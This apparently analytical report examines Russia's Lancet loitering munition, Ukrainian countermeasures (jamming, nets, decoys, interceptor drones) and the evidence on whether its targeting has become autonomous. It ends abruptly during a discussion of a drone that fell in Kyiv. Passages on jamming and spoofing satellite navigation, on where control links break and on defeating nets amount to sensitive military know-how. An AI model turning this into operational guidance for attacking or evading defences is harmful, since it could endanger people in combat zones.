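# Ukrainian countermeasures against Russia's Lancet drone and the pressure toward autonomous targeting

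## What is a Lancet, and when does it need its operator?

The Lancet is a Russian loitering munition, a drone that can circle over an area before diving onto a target and exploding. ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the arms maker Kalashnikov Concern, builds it, and Russian forces use it mostly against Ukrainian artillery. A soldier on the ground normally steers it by radio while watching video from a camera in its nose. Ukraine jams the radio connection, hangs nets over its guns, sets out decoys and shoots down the reconnaissance drones that work alongside the Lancet. Some analysts think the jamming also gives the maker a reason to put target recognition on board, so that the drone can still attack after losing its operator. People may then have less say over what it hits. Whether this happens depends first on how much of an attack needs the operator.

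### The weapon and its targets

ZALA showed two versions of the Lancet at a Moscow arms exhibition in 2019, one with a payload of about 3 kg and a smaller one limited to 1 kg, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Russia’s homegrown Lancet drone became so feared in Ukraine* (2023). Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* dates the first use in Ukraine to the summer of 2022, and larger numbers arrived late that year. The trade site Army Technology lists a range of 40 km, a speed of up to 110 km/h, a flight time of 40 minutes and a warhead of up to 5 kg. The drone accelerates to about 300 km/h in its final dive, according to Grey Dynamics' *Lancet 3*. One drone costs about $35,000, according to an estimate from the open-source project Oryx cited in *Russian Sparta Unit Used 100 Lancet UAVs, Hitting Only Three Targets* (Safronov, 2026).

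A Lancet has less time to loiter than the term "loitering munition" suggests. At 110 km/h, it can fly about 73 km in 40 minutes. If it is sent against a gun 40 km away, it spends about 22 minutes getting there and has about 18 left to search, so it helps if the crew knows roughly where the gun is before launch. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a later model, introduced in 2023 with more battery capacity and better antennas, can reach 100 km when a second drone relays its signals.

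Artillery became the Lancet's main target because Russian guns were losing their duel with Ukraine's. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the London think tank RUSI, describes how Western-supplied guns and rockets kept Russian artillery too far from the front in 2023 to hit Ukrainian guns. The Lancet could reach them. LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that tracks Ukrainian losses, recorded just over 1,800 Lancet uses in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery and rocket launchers. Crews have also hit radars, air defence launchers, tanks and, twice in the autumn of 2023, fighter jets parked at an airfield. British military intelligence, in a report carried by Ukrinform's *Russia uses Lancets to attack priority targets*, called the weapon a "step change" for a force that had used small drones mainly to look for targets. However, a tally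 of strikes can miss failed launches, and Safronov relays a pro-Russian militant's complaint that one unit got three hits from about 100 Lancets in the summer of 2026.

### An attack, stage by stage

A ZALA reconnaissance drone, the Z-16, usually searches for the target first because it can stay up for four hours. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, it then stays in contact with the target until a Lancet arrives. At this stage the attack depends on the Z-16's radio link, because its operator has to receive its pictures and send it commands. If Ukraine breaks that link, the Lancet crew has no position to aim for. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans infer from strike videos, press coverage and interviews that some crews search with the Lancet's own camera instead.

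Before launch, the operator loads data about the target area into the Lancet, as Kyiv Post's *What is the Lancet?* notes. Two soldiers then launch the drone from a catapult, and it flies to the area along a preset route, though the operator can steer it in real time. On this leg the drone mainly needs to know its position, and accounts of how it does so conflict. Grey Dynamics writes that the Lancet avoids jamming by using maps loaded in advance instead of satellite connectivity. *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso's study for the Institute for Science and International Security, draws on images of downed and dismantled drones. It reports a satellite-navigation receiver with some built-in resistance to interference. The physical evidence deserves more weight. Grey Dynamics may only mean that the Lancet has no satellite communications link, since its own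 article also lists a navigation module among the foreign parts.

A Lancet that loses either its video link or its positioning signal may still be able to keep flying. An operator with working video can steer by roads and rivers even when the drone has lost track of its position. A drone with a good position fix can in principle follow its loaded route without an operator. If both signals fail, the drone has only its own estimate of where it is.

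The operator matters much more over the target area. Someone has to find the gun in the video, judge that it is the right object and point the drone at it, so the drone must be able to send video and receive commands. Jamming interferes with the receiver, so it can block commands to the drone while video still reaches the operator. Bronk and Watling (2024) observe in *Mass Precision Strike*, an earlier RUSI study, that many drones can still send data when they can no longer receive any. The operator may then see the target clearly but be unable to control the drone. If the video is lost instead, the operator can still send commands but cannot see what to aim at.

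To keep both flowing, Russian crews use the reconnaissance drone as a relay drone, which passes signals between the operator and the Lancet. In *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, Mironov (2026) quotes a drone operator who says the ZALA aircraft hovers over the target and keeps the Lancet connected almost to the ground. State media have reason to advertise success, but Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe the same pairing, as does Ukrainska Pravda.

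How much a Lancet needs its operator during the dive depends on target lock, software that keeps following an object a person has already chosen. Steering by hand requires video and commands until impact, and at 300 km/h the drone covers a kilometre in twelve seconds, so even a short interruption can cause a miss. With a lock, the drone can continue its attack if the link drops. Grey Dynamics reports that the Lancet goes "offline" once it has acquired a target and that jamming then has no effect. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans date the use of automated guidance in the final approach to the end of 2023. The Vesti operator's account suggests that crews still keep the link for as long as they can, perhaps to correct a faulty lock. A Lancet with a working lock therefore needs its operator in the middle of the flight, from arrival over the area until a person has picked an object and the software is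 following it.

The impact destroys the Lancet's camera, so the reconnaissance drone films the result. If the Lancet missed, the reconnaissance operator calls for another, and in 2024 Russian crews typically launched one after another until one hit. Without that video, the crew has to guess whether the gun is still there and whether it merits a second Lancet.

### How the link breaks

A radio receiver has to pick its signal out of background noise. Jamming works by adding so much noise that the receiver cannot use the signal. Its success depends on how strong the signal and the jamming are at the receiver, and both weaken with distance. Near the front line, a Russian drone is close to its operator. Further into Ukrainian territory, it is closer to Ukrainian jammers than to the transmitter that commands it, and Bronk and Watling write that keeping control becomes a problem there. A relay drone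 helps by bringing a Russian transmitter closer, but it also gives Ukraine another aircraft to shoot down. If the relay is shot down, a Lancet that depends on it loses its link.

Satellite navigation uses a separate signal, which can be jammed or faked. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and a receiver calculates its own position by comparing how long the broadcasts from at least four satellites took to arrive. The signals are very faint when they reach the receiver, so they are easy to jam. An opponent can also broadcast false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. This can do more damage than jamming, because a drone that receives nothing can switch to another navigation method, while a deceived one may fly to the wrong place without detecting the error. Both techniques can also disrupt the defender's own equipment, since Ukrainian and Russian forces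 both use satellite navigation. Bronk and Watling expect that an army will rarely block all of the satellite systems at once.

The link can also fail without jamming. Control links generally need a clear line between transmitter and receiver. Crews fly low to stay out of sight of air defences, so a ridge, a wood or a row of buildings can block the signal. At 40 km the curve of the Earth gets in the way even over flat ground. Ukrainian firms met this problem when they built their own equivalents of the Lancet. One manufacturer told Ukrainska Pravda that its relay drone had to prevent signal loss from terrain and obstacles as well as from electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. Signal loss is more likely during the final dive, which takes the drone down to ground level, and Ukrainian makers are adding automatic guidance to cover that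 stretch. Some of the demand for onboard guidance would therefore exist even without jamming.

### Four functions that reports call "AI"

Writers often use one word for quite different Lancet abilities. Army Technology states that the drone can "autonomously execute precision strikes", yet the same article describes live video and a television guidance unit for the last part of the flight. Faragasso reports that an onboard computer enables the Lancet to seek and track objects autonomously, and later describes such computers as a way to identify possible targets and pass the information to a ground operator. These two arrangements involve very different levels of human control. ZALA uses a single name, IRRA, for both the Lancet's guidance and its target recognition.

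Navigating without satellites is the most modest of these abilities. A drone can estimate its position by measuring its movements since launch, with errors that grow as it flies, or it can compare its camera images with a stored map. Bronk and Watling judge that such methods tend to be accurate enough to bring a munition over a target but not to hit it precisely. An operator or a target lock still has to guide the munition the rest of the way, and the lock follows an object that a person chose.

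Target recognition is software that identifies the type of object the camera sees, such as a tank or a truck. Bronk and Watling warn that decoys and camouflage can fool it unless a human or outside data provides a check. Target selection is the decision to attack a particular object, and either a person or the machine can make it. A drone may recognise every vehicle in a field and still wait for an operator to choose one.

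The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* calls this perhaps the closest thing to a standard definition. It also quotes Zachary Kallenborn, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, who objects that the term "autonomous weapon" covers too much. The ICRC's definition includes even landmines. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person switches the weapon on, and it then applies force when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape or heat signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore cannot know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, when, or where.

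This definition covers machine target selection when the drone then strikes without human intervention. Two of the four functions fall outside it, because the ICRC explicitly excludes weapons whose autonomy lies only in navigation or in "locking on" to pre-defined targets. A Lancet that navigates without satellites and, after losing its link, dives onto a howitzer its operator marked is therefore not an autonomous weapon under this definition, even if the operator could have done little in the last seconds.

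If recognition software labels a target "howitzer" on the operator's screen and the operator decides whether to attack, the software is an aid to human judgement, which the ICRC treats separately. If the same label triggers the dive, it is a target profile, and the weapon meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. The two cases are hard to distinguish from the evidence. A capable computer in the wreckage shows that recognition was possible, but not whether it was connected to the decision to attack. In footage of a box closing around a vehicle, viewers cannot tell whether the operator or the software drew the box.

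Suppose an operator locks a Lancet onto a truck, smoke covers the truck for a second, and the software picks up a similar one parked beside it. Nobody chose the second truck, and the ICRC's wording about pre-defined targets does not obviously settle how to classify the strike. Still, a slipped lock is an error in a system built to follow a human choice. If the Lancet loses its link while the operator is still searching the video, there is no human choice to follow yet. Better navigation will keep it over the right area, but target lock cannot help because no target has been marked. To complete the attack without its operator, the Lancet would need software that recognizes targets and selects one to attack. The ICRC notes that certain loitering munitions already in use do this or have a mode that does.

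## What have jamming, nets and decoys done to Lancet attacks?

Ukraine has always used other defenses alongside jamming to stop Lancets. If jamming is pushing ZALA toward onboard target selection, it should have foiled many Russian attacks, but there is little public evidence of how many. The evidence is clearer for nets, decoys and interceptor drones, which bring down other drones.

### Jamming

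The most detailed public document on jamming Lancets is of uncertain origin. *Radioelektronische Gegenmassnahmen gegen Drohne „Lanzet“* (2023), posted by the Austrian defence magazine Militär Aktuell, is a German machine translation of a text that circulated on Russian social media from May 2023. The Russian translators claimed to have worked from guidance that Ukraine's General Staff issued that February, but the text carries an approval from 15 March. According to an opening note in the German version, it is unclear whether the original is authentic, whether the technical passages are translated accurately, and what effect the recommended measures had in battle. The document is best read as a plausible account of what Ukraine knew in early 2023.

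The guidance describes the Lancet as hard to detect and jam. The drone is small, fairly fast and made of composite material, and it flies low in an area crowded with other radio signals. Ukrainian units had to notice it, then locate it and its control point, and then disrupt its signals "if possible". The guidance treats jamming as one measure to combine with camouflage, concealed movement and protective nets. Its estimates of jammer performance come from calculation. The only Lancet loss it documents was caused by small arms fire, and the officers who wrote it had no complete Lancet to examine.

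They write that Russian forces stopped jamming satellite navigation in the area just before launching a Lancet. Russia would have had little reason to do this if the Lancet could navigate without satellites, at least at that time.

The guidance conflicts with later accounts over relay drones. It found no sign that the ZALA reconnaissance drone was passing on the Lancet's signals. Radio recordings did not show it, and the deepest strike known at the time landed about 13 km beyond the front line, which a crew on the ground could reach without a relay. In strike videos from hilly Donetsk and Luhansk, the picture broke off when the Lancet was 10 to 30 metres from its target, as it would if rising ground had blocked the signal to a receiver on the surface. A relay drone overhead should have kept the picture going until the explosion. In the flat country around Mykolaiv and Zaporizhzhia the picture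 did last that long, but it would have done so with or without a relay, so those videos are little help in telling whether one was used.

Later sources, including Ukrainska Pravda, treat the relay as routine. In November 2023 a Lancet struck an airbase about 45 miles (72 km) from the nearest front line. At that distance the drone would probably have needed either fixed coordinates or a relay, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* (2023). The accounts are easiest to reconcile if Russian crews started relaying during 2023, after the Ukrainian officers had done their analysis. The officers may also have missed early cases, because they relied on recordings of a limited number of attacks and on videos that the Russian side had chosen to publish.

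Relaying helps a Lancet withstand jamming, but it also extends the drone's range, so Russia's adoption of relaying does not prove that jamming had been stopping many attacks. Direct evidence of jamming's effect is scarce. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian paratroopers destroy Russian Lancet drone* describes an anti-aircraft missile battery that destroyed a Lancet "in cooperation with an electronic warfare unit". The brigade did not say whether that unit had jammed the drone or only detected it.

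By August 2025 some analysts thought Ukraine relied too heavily on electronic warfare in general. *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, urged Ukraine and its partners to invest in ways of physically destroying drones. It argued that Russia, with Chinese help, was producing drones that resist interference better. Much of its evidence concerns small drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and have no radio link to jam, whereas the Lancet still has one.

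### Nets and the sensor that answers them

Nets act in the last few metres of an attack, so they work the same way whether a person or software is steering the drone. Early Lancets tended to tangle in the mesh and fail to detonate properly. Kyiv Post reported that a camouflage net strung above a T-72 tank stopped two of them in autumn 2022. In 2023 the newspaper judged netting and fencing the most effective defence up to then. A photograph from January 2023 shows another Lancet stuck in a metal net over the position of a Krab, a Polish-made self-propelled gun.

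Ukrainian firms turned the idea into a manufactured shelter, which soldiers call the "Lancet catcher". It is a steel frame ten metres long and five high, covered in camouflaged mesh and weighing about a ton. The steel company Metinvest supplied 32 of them to the most dangerous parts of the front. The Odessa Journal reports that the remains of Lancets have been found in the mesh.

Russia responded with a sensor that measures the distance to the target and sets off the warhead before the drone touches anything. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new Lancet suicide drone model evades Ukraine’s defenses* (2023) describes a Russian video from 9 November 2023 in which a Lancet explodes a few metres short of an armoured vehicle. The explosion forms a narrow jet that crosses the gap and can pierce armour. Faragasso also reports a rangefinder that defeats protective cages, and Ukrainska Pravda identifies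 the device as a laser sensor on the model introduced that year. The idea may be older than the video, since guidance attributed to the General Staff already listed a fuse that could work without contact.

Nets have still stopped some Lancets. In April 2024 a Russian video purported to show a hit on an AS-90, a British-made self-propelled gun, shortly after it had returned from firing. Militarnyi's *Grid protected the AS-90 from the Russian Lancet* reports that nets stopped the drone when it flew into a gap between the wooden pillars of the gun's shelter. The gun stood in a pit more than three metres deep under a layer of pine beams, so the nets were part of a fairly elaborate fortification. Oliynyk (2026), in *Russian Lancet drone is caught in anti-drone net on Sloviansk front*, relays a more recent case from Ukraine's 11th Army Corps, in which a net caught a Lancet that was hunting passing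 cars well behind the front. The corps acknowledged "widespread scepticism" about nets but called them effective when units install them properly and securely.

It is unclear why these nets worked, since the Lancet has a sensor meant to counter them. Some Lancets may lack the sensor, or it may sometimes fail to trigger in time. The photographs can't be used to tell how often nets succeed, because Ukrainian units publish pictures of the Lancets they catch, while failures are more likely to appear in Russian videos. Ukrainian authorities evidently still think nets are worthwhile. The Institute for the Study of War notes that in the summer of 2025 they were hanging nets along highways in Donetsk Oblast, including one that runs between 25 and 54 km from the front. The nets were meant to protect traffic from several kinds of drone, including Lancets.

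### Decoys and camouflage

Camouflage is meant to keep the Lancet's crew from finding a target, but it has limits against a drone with a good camera. A Ukrainian source told The Kyiv Independent that even when equipment is hidden in bushes, the Lancet "sees the silhouette from far away". Decoys are instead meant to draw the crew to a false target.

Metinvest builds many of Ukraine's decoys from metal frames and wooden panels, often on wheels. They include copies of Soviet-designed and American howitzers, mortars and air defence radars, and some of the false radars have antennas that turn. Soldiers can assemble a false gun in about 20 minutes. Militarnyi's *Invaders spend precision ammunition on Ukrainian weapon mock-ups* reports that the company had delivered 250 imitation guns and radars. In October 2023 Metinvest (2023) republished an adapted Wall Street Journal article saying that about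 half of its decoys had been destroyed. CNN put the number destroyed in the hundreds, according to Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*. These figures appear to come from the manufacturer, which has good reason to advertise its losses. Its spokesman said, "The sooner our decoys are destroyed, the better for us." The figures also cover every Russian weapon, not only Lancets.

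Metinvest's best-known decoy success shows why the overall figures are weak evidence about Lancets. In 2023 Russia struck a decoy P-18 radar 55 km behind the front and announced that it had destroyed a valuable target. Militarnyi's article on the strike says that even Lancet operators, whose drones come very close, cannot recognise such decoys. But Business Insider's *Ukraine's decoys are getting even more elaborate* (2023) cites Metinvest as saying that a missile hit the radar, so no Lancet operator was looking at it in the final seconds.

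Lancets have hit decoys in at least two documented cases. According to 19FortyFive, one struck a fake launcher for the German IRIS-T air defence system in Kherson Oblast during Ukraine's counter-offensive. In November 2023, another hit a replica of an Su-25 attack aircraft at an airfield where Lancets had hit two jets earlier that autumn. Russian channels first reported that the strike had destroyed a real aircraft. The War Zone noticed in the Lancet's footage that the replica had a tarpaulin in place of a cockpit, and engine tubes that hung under the wings instead of blending into them. The operator had the same view during the approach, and a second drone was watching from above.

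A decoy that draws a Lancet costs Russia a $35,000 drone, and Metinvest's spokesman describes the decoys as "much, much cheaper" than the weapons they attract. Less is known about how Russian crews have adapted. Ukrainska Pravda lists a thermal camera on the 2023 Lancet, which should help crews identify decoys that have no warm engine, but there is no public count of decoys that crews recognised and did not attack.

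### Interceptor drones and the fall of 2024

The number of Lancet strikes recorded by LostArmour, a pro-Russian tracking site, fell sharply in the autumn of 2024. Isegoria's blog post *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025) quotes figures that the technology journalist David Hambling published in November 2024. LostArmour recorded 180 strikes in August, 81 in September, 100 in October and 24 in a little over half of November. The daily rate fell by more than 70%, from almost six in August to at most 1.6 in November.

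Hambling attributed the fall in Lancet attacks to interceptor drones, which were destroying the reconnaissance and relay drones that work with Lancets, though few Lancets themselves at the time. Losing one of these support drones can leave a Lancet crew unable to find targets, relay signals or record the result of a strike. Reconnaissance drones are also easier to intercept because they circle for hours, while a Lancet is in transit. Kulakova, in *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%*, summarises the same reporting. Ukraine fitted small ground-attack quadcopters with shrapnel warheads and better batteries. Shoulder-fired missiles could also hit reconnaissance drones, but they were too expensive to use routinely. The EurAsian Times' *Stunning Battle Of UAVs! Ukraine’s FVP Drone ‘Crashes Into’ Russian Suicide Drone* cites a Ukrainian claim that more than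 100 reconnaissance drones were downed within weeks.

The LostArmour figures don't support the 90% in Kulakova's headline, which roughly matches a comparison of all of August with only part of November. The article also quotes Serhii Sternenko, an activist who raises money for drones, as saying that Russian reconnaissance drones and their strikes on deep rear targets had decreased by up to 90%, which is a different measure.

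Other factors could also have reduced the number of strikes. Kyiv Post reports that in one case Ukrainian special forces tracked a reconnaissance drone, found a mobile launcher with containers for ZALA and Lancet drones, and directed a rocket strike onto it. Russian forces may also have had cheaper options. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in 2025 that they were using Lancets less often than the Molniya, a simpler winged attack drone, probably because of the Lancet's price and a shortage of trained operators. Hambling's explanation fits the way Lancet crews work and probably accounts for much of the drop in strikes, but LostArmour's monthly totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

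Interceptors have since become a danger to the Lancet itself. A unit of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade brought one down in June 2024. After a later interception, The EurAsian Times quoted Hambling as saying that hitting a Lancet in flight was difficult, but that the problem might have been solved and many more interceptions would follow. Russia added a system that makes the Lancet manoeuvre to escape. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drone Catches Up With and Destroys a Lancet Maneuvering Drone* describes a 2025 video in which an interceptor catches a Lancet despite its evasive action. By April 2026, Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, was telling Ukrainska Pravda that countermeasures were making the Lancet less effective, largely because Ukrainian forces were using more interceptors against both Lancets and reconnaissance drones. Brave1 has an interest in promoting such technology,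 but its account is consistent with the earlier evidence.

### Newer counts and their limits

Ukraine's official figures for 2026 are much larger than LostArmour's. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (2026) lists 820 Lancets and 1,031 reconnaissance drones for that month. The trade site Defensemirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) gives just over 4,000 recorded uses from the start of the war to November 2025. Ukraine would have intercepted about a fifth as many Lancets in one month as trackers had recorded in more than three years. Russia may be launching far more Lancets than before, published videos may capture only a small share of launches, or Ukrainian units may be counting similar-looking drones as Lancets. The items in the ministry's list also add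 up to 5,359, well above the figure in its headline.

The 820 figure has no good baseline. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian air defense forces destroy over 11,000 Russian drones, missiles in October*, which carries the air force's tally for October 2025, doesn't count Lancets separately. It lists 591 reconnaissance drones destroyed, a figure that had risen by about three quarters by August 2026. Either more interceptors or more Russian flights could explain that rise.

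Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 90% російських «Ланцетів» і «Молній»* (2026) reports the most recent count. According to the General Staff, Russia used 7,947 Molniyas and Lancets between 29 October and 4 November 2026, and Ukraine neutralised 7,225 of them, or almost 91%. This is more useful than a count of interceptions alone because it includes the number launched. But it combines the two types, and the cheap Molniya probably makes up most of the total, so the success rate against Lancets could be much lower than 91%.

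ZALA, the Lancet's manufacturer, continues to advertise successes. ZALA (2026) claimed strikes in February at distances beyond 100 km, on targets including a French-made Caesar gun. In November the company said regular Lancet attacks on radars were blinding Ukrainian forces, according to Lenta.ru's *Российские «Ланцеты» ослепят ВСУ* (2026). Lancets evidently still get through, but the hits ZALA chooses to publicize don't show how many attacks failed.

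LostArmour's figures have a similar weakness. They count published videos, and Hambling says the site has a semi-official role in supplying data to ZALA. Several videos may show attacks on the same gun, because crews often strike a target repeatedly. A recorded hit may also leave the target working. RUSI's *Spiking The Guns* (2024) cites a Ukrainian officer who said he had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online although it "remained alive and well". Russian videos also presented the attacks on the AS-90 and the false Su-25 as successful.

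Jamming's effect is the hardest to find in these counts. If a Lancet loses its control link and crashes in a field, its crew has no strike to publish, so LostArmour has nothing to record. A Ukrainian unit may not know the drone was there. If it does report the loss, the drone goes into a total that the Ministry of Defence credits jointly to aircraft, missile units, electronic warfare, drone units and mobile gun crews. No public count separates jammed Lancets from those shot down.

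## How much of the targeting has ZALA moved on board?

Fairly good public evidence indicates that a Lancet can follow a target its operator has chosen. Weaker evidence suggests that newer Lancets recognise types of vehicle. No well-documented attack shows a Lancet selecting a target by itself, although its makers have hinted at that ability since 2019.

### What the makers claimed, 2019 to 2023

ZALA's KUB, a small attack drone that preceded the Lancet, was exhibited in Abu Dhabi in early 2019. Rostec, the state corporation that includes Kalashnikov, said the drone would be guided by coordinates entered by hand or by an image from its camera. Rostec did not claim that the KUB could recognise anything.

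Kalashnikov went further with the Lancet that June, calling it "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target", according to Russian Aviation's *Kalashnikov presented precision UAV weapon system ZALA LANCET* (2019). Read literally, that describes target selection. The company's executives claimed less that summer. Army Recognition reported that Kalashnikov's director general told reporters an operator could control the Lancet even in the last stage of flight. According to Air Recognition, Alexander Zakharov, then ZALA's chief designer, told the news agency TASS that the drone could independently detect "the assigned target", which may mean only that it finds a target a person has chosen.

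ZALA first advertised onboard recognition on 27 August 2019, in *NEW TECHNOLOGY BASED ON ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE AIVI*. The software was supposed to recognise more than 1,000 objects at once by class and type. ZALA's suggested uses included aerial reconnaissance, rescue work and spotting fires or illegal dumps. The announcement did not mention the KUB or the Lancet.

Other writers made that connection later. After photographs of a downed KUB appeared in March 2022, WIRED's *Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare* (2022) reported that the KUB was promoted as capable of recognition "by class and type in real time". Gregory Allen checked the claim in CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* and found that it rested mainly on the AIVI release and the 2019 KUB announcement. Allen thought the KUB probably used target lock, like an Israeli drone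 whose operator picks a target from the video. Army Technology still lists AIVI as part of the KUB and repeats the release's claim that it increases the area covered per flight 60-fold.

Allen also gave a technical reason for doubt. Recognition software learns from labelled pictures that resemble what it will see in use, and in peacetime an army has few such pictures of an enemy's vehicles. The war was starting to supply them. Allen quoted an unnamed Russian military source who told the news agency RIA Novosti in 2022 that reconnaissance and strike drones would receive a digital catalogue of NATO equipment. The drones would use it to recognize vehicles and send a map of enemy positions to people at a command post.

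Kalashnikov's president said in August 2022 that the group would focus on "fire-and-forget" munitions, according to Air Recognition's *Kalashnikov Group plans to further develop loitering munitions*. The term normally means that a person picks the target and the weapon then follows it unaided, so his statement also describes target lock.

In a television interview in July 2023, Zakharov rejected the label "artificial intelligence" for the Lancet. He said the drone worked through specific algorithms and decision-making processes, according to Israel Noticias, a Spanish-language site that appears to be retelling an article by David Hambling. The wording may have changed in translation, and it doesn't make clear which decisions the algorithms made, since target lock, recognition and selection all run on algorithms.

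ZALA's statements show what it wanted buyers and the public to believe at the time, but they are weak evidence of how the drone performs because the company gains from making its drones sound advanced. Zakharov's remark deserves somewhat more weight than the 2019 slogan because he was playing the product down.

### The "target acquired" videos

On 18 October 2023 a Lancet attacked an RM-70 rocket launcher about 9 km from the front line near Toretsk. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* reports that the operator first kept the vehicle inside a large square frame on the screen. A green border then closed around it, the message "target acquired" appeared, and the crosshair stayed on the vehicle until the strike.

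Russian Telegram channels concluded that the Lancet could now detect and recognise targets independently, according to EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia’s Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets*. The footage fits target lock better, since the operator had framed the launcher before the software marked it. Some channels also attributed the ability to a newer model of drone, but the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express thought, from its wings, that it was an ordinary Lancet with new software. If so, the Lancet's abilities can change without visibly changing the aircraft.

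Claims of full autonomy continued anyway. In December the military analyst Mikhail Kuzovkin told the Russian channel REN TV that the Lancet acquired its targets without the operator, which would mean that it selected them itself. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian drones at the American research organisation CNA, had heard the Lancet described as both semi-automatic and fully autonomous. He attributed this to the Russian defence ministry's wish to promote a revolutionary weapon. Israel Noticias, which relays both men's remarks, adds that the lock message appeared in only a limited number of attacks on tanks and artillery. Operators may still have been steering by hand against targets that were harder to see.

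The clearest view of the software at work comes from a video dated 29 January 2024, in which a Lancet locks onto a CV-90 infantry fighting vehicle, then swerves at the last moment into a pile of rubble. A successful strike can look the same whether a person or software is steering. But an operator who could see the vehicle had little reason to turn away from it, so the software was probably steering and lost its lock. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) also refers to reported glitches in the Lancet's lock-on mode in late 2023 and early 2024.

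On 14 February Hambling wrote in Forbes that the lock message and the box had been missing from Lancet videos for about two weeks. He concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t* put this to Bendett; Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory; and Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security. All three found it plausible. Bendett had already spoken to Hambling for the Forbes article, so his agreement adds less than that of the other two. Kott said he had seen no independent confirmation and doubted that any could exist.

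Hambling's reading is reasonable, but two weeks of videos is a small sample. ZALA or the army could have hidden the display while leaving the software running, or published only videos without the display after an embarrassing miss. Breaking Defense points out that a box on the screen may only highlight the target for the operator. The videos show that some software was following objects, but not whether ZALA later switched it off.

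If ZALA did withdraw the feature, it was not for long. By 1 March 2024, Lancet screens were showing the vehicle's name instead of a generic lock message, according to SOFX's *Russia’s Lancet Drone May Have Autonomous Targeting Capabilities* (2024). The names included the Leopard 2 tank and the 2S1 Gvozdika, a Soviet-designed self-propelled gun. This is the best public evidence from that period for target recognition. A crew member may still have entered the name, since the reconnaissance drone had usually identified the target beforehand.

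The videos don't support SOFX's suggestion that the new display may help the Lancet select targets without direct human intervention. Someone sent the drone towards a target that a scout had already spotted, and the label doesn't show whether the software or the operator made the final choice. Recognising a vehicle's type would not be enough to choose targets safely. Both armies use the Gvozdika, so software that identifies only the type cannot distinguish a Russian one from a Ukrainian one.

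### Which drone does the recognising?

Novichkov's *IDEX 2025* reports that at the 2025 IDEX arms fair in Abu Dhabi, ZALA advertised an export system, the Lancet-E, as having "elements of artificial intelligence" and recognizing military and civilian targets. But the Lancet-E is a set made up of a Z-16 reconnaissance drone and two types of attack drone, so the recognition claim could be true even if only the Z-16 can recognize targets.

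ZALA's statements about the Z-16 are more specific but hard to reconcile. In March 2025 the company said that all its special-purpose drones already carried onboard AI to search for and identify priority targets, according to www1.ru's *Russian Reconnaissance Drones Learn to Evade Interceptors with New Technology* (2025). A year later it presented the Z-16 as its first reconnaissance drone with onboard machine vision, according to www1.ru (2026). Either ZALA exaggerated in 2025 or the newer equipment does something the earlier software could not.

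According to ZALA, the Z-16 detects and marks objects in its video, including camouflaged equipment, and sends the results to the ground station. ZALA's *Intelligence reconnaissance* calls this software IRRA, the same name as the Lancet's own system. It claims that the software can pick out a firing gun or a concentration of equipment and pass the data to strike units. In January 2026 ZALA described integration with the Z-16 as the core of the Lancet's success.

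This arrangement would move target recognition onto the Z-16, with little of it on the Lancet. The Z-16 finds a howitzer, people on the ground decide to attack it, and the Lancet needs only a target lock for the last part of the flight. The crew still depends on the Z-16's radio link. Unless a report specifies which aircraft carried the software, a claim that "the Lancet" recognises targets may refer to the whole system.

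### A Lancet in central Kyiv

On the morning of 16 March 2026, pieces of a drone fell near the Independence Monument in central Kyiv. Defense Express identified it as a Lancet and, according to Kyiv Post, preliminarily concluded that it used AI to fly in a swarm, navigate and strike without communicating with an operator. That would have been the first strong evidence of a Lancet selecting its own target.

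The published evidence was weaker. The fragments included an X-shaped tail with a propeller behind it, which helped to identify the model. They also had coloured circles like those on the V2U, another Russian drone with autonomous features, and Defense Express thought that these helped drones to keep formation. Flying in formation requires a drone to recognise its neighbours, but not to choose a target. According to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, the retired major Oleksii Hetman said on television that drones of this kind search for targets using stored images and need no control signal, but he was explaining how such a drone would work, not presenting evidence from the wreck.

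Distance also made an ordinary Lancet seem unlikely. Kyiv is more than 200 km from the Russian border and about 90 km from Belarus, while Kyiv Post gives the Lancet's usual communication range as 50 km. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that no Lancet could reach the city because it lacked the battery capacity and radio range. In Interfax-Ukraine's *No Lancets can reach Kyiv* (2026), he suggested that Shaheds, the larger long-range drones Russia uses against cities, had dropped the debris as part of an information operation, but said it was too early for a definitive judgement.

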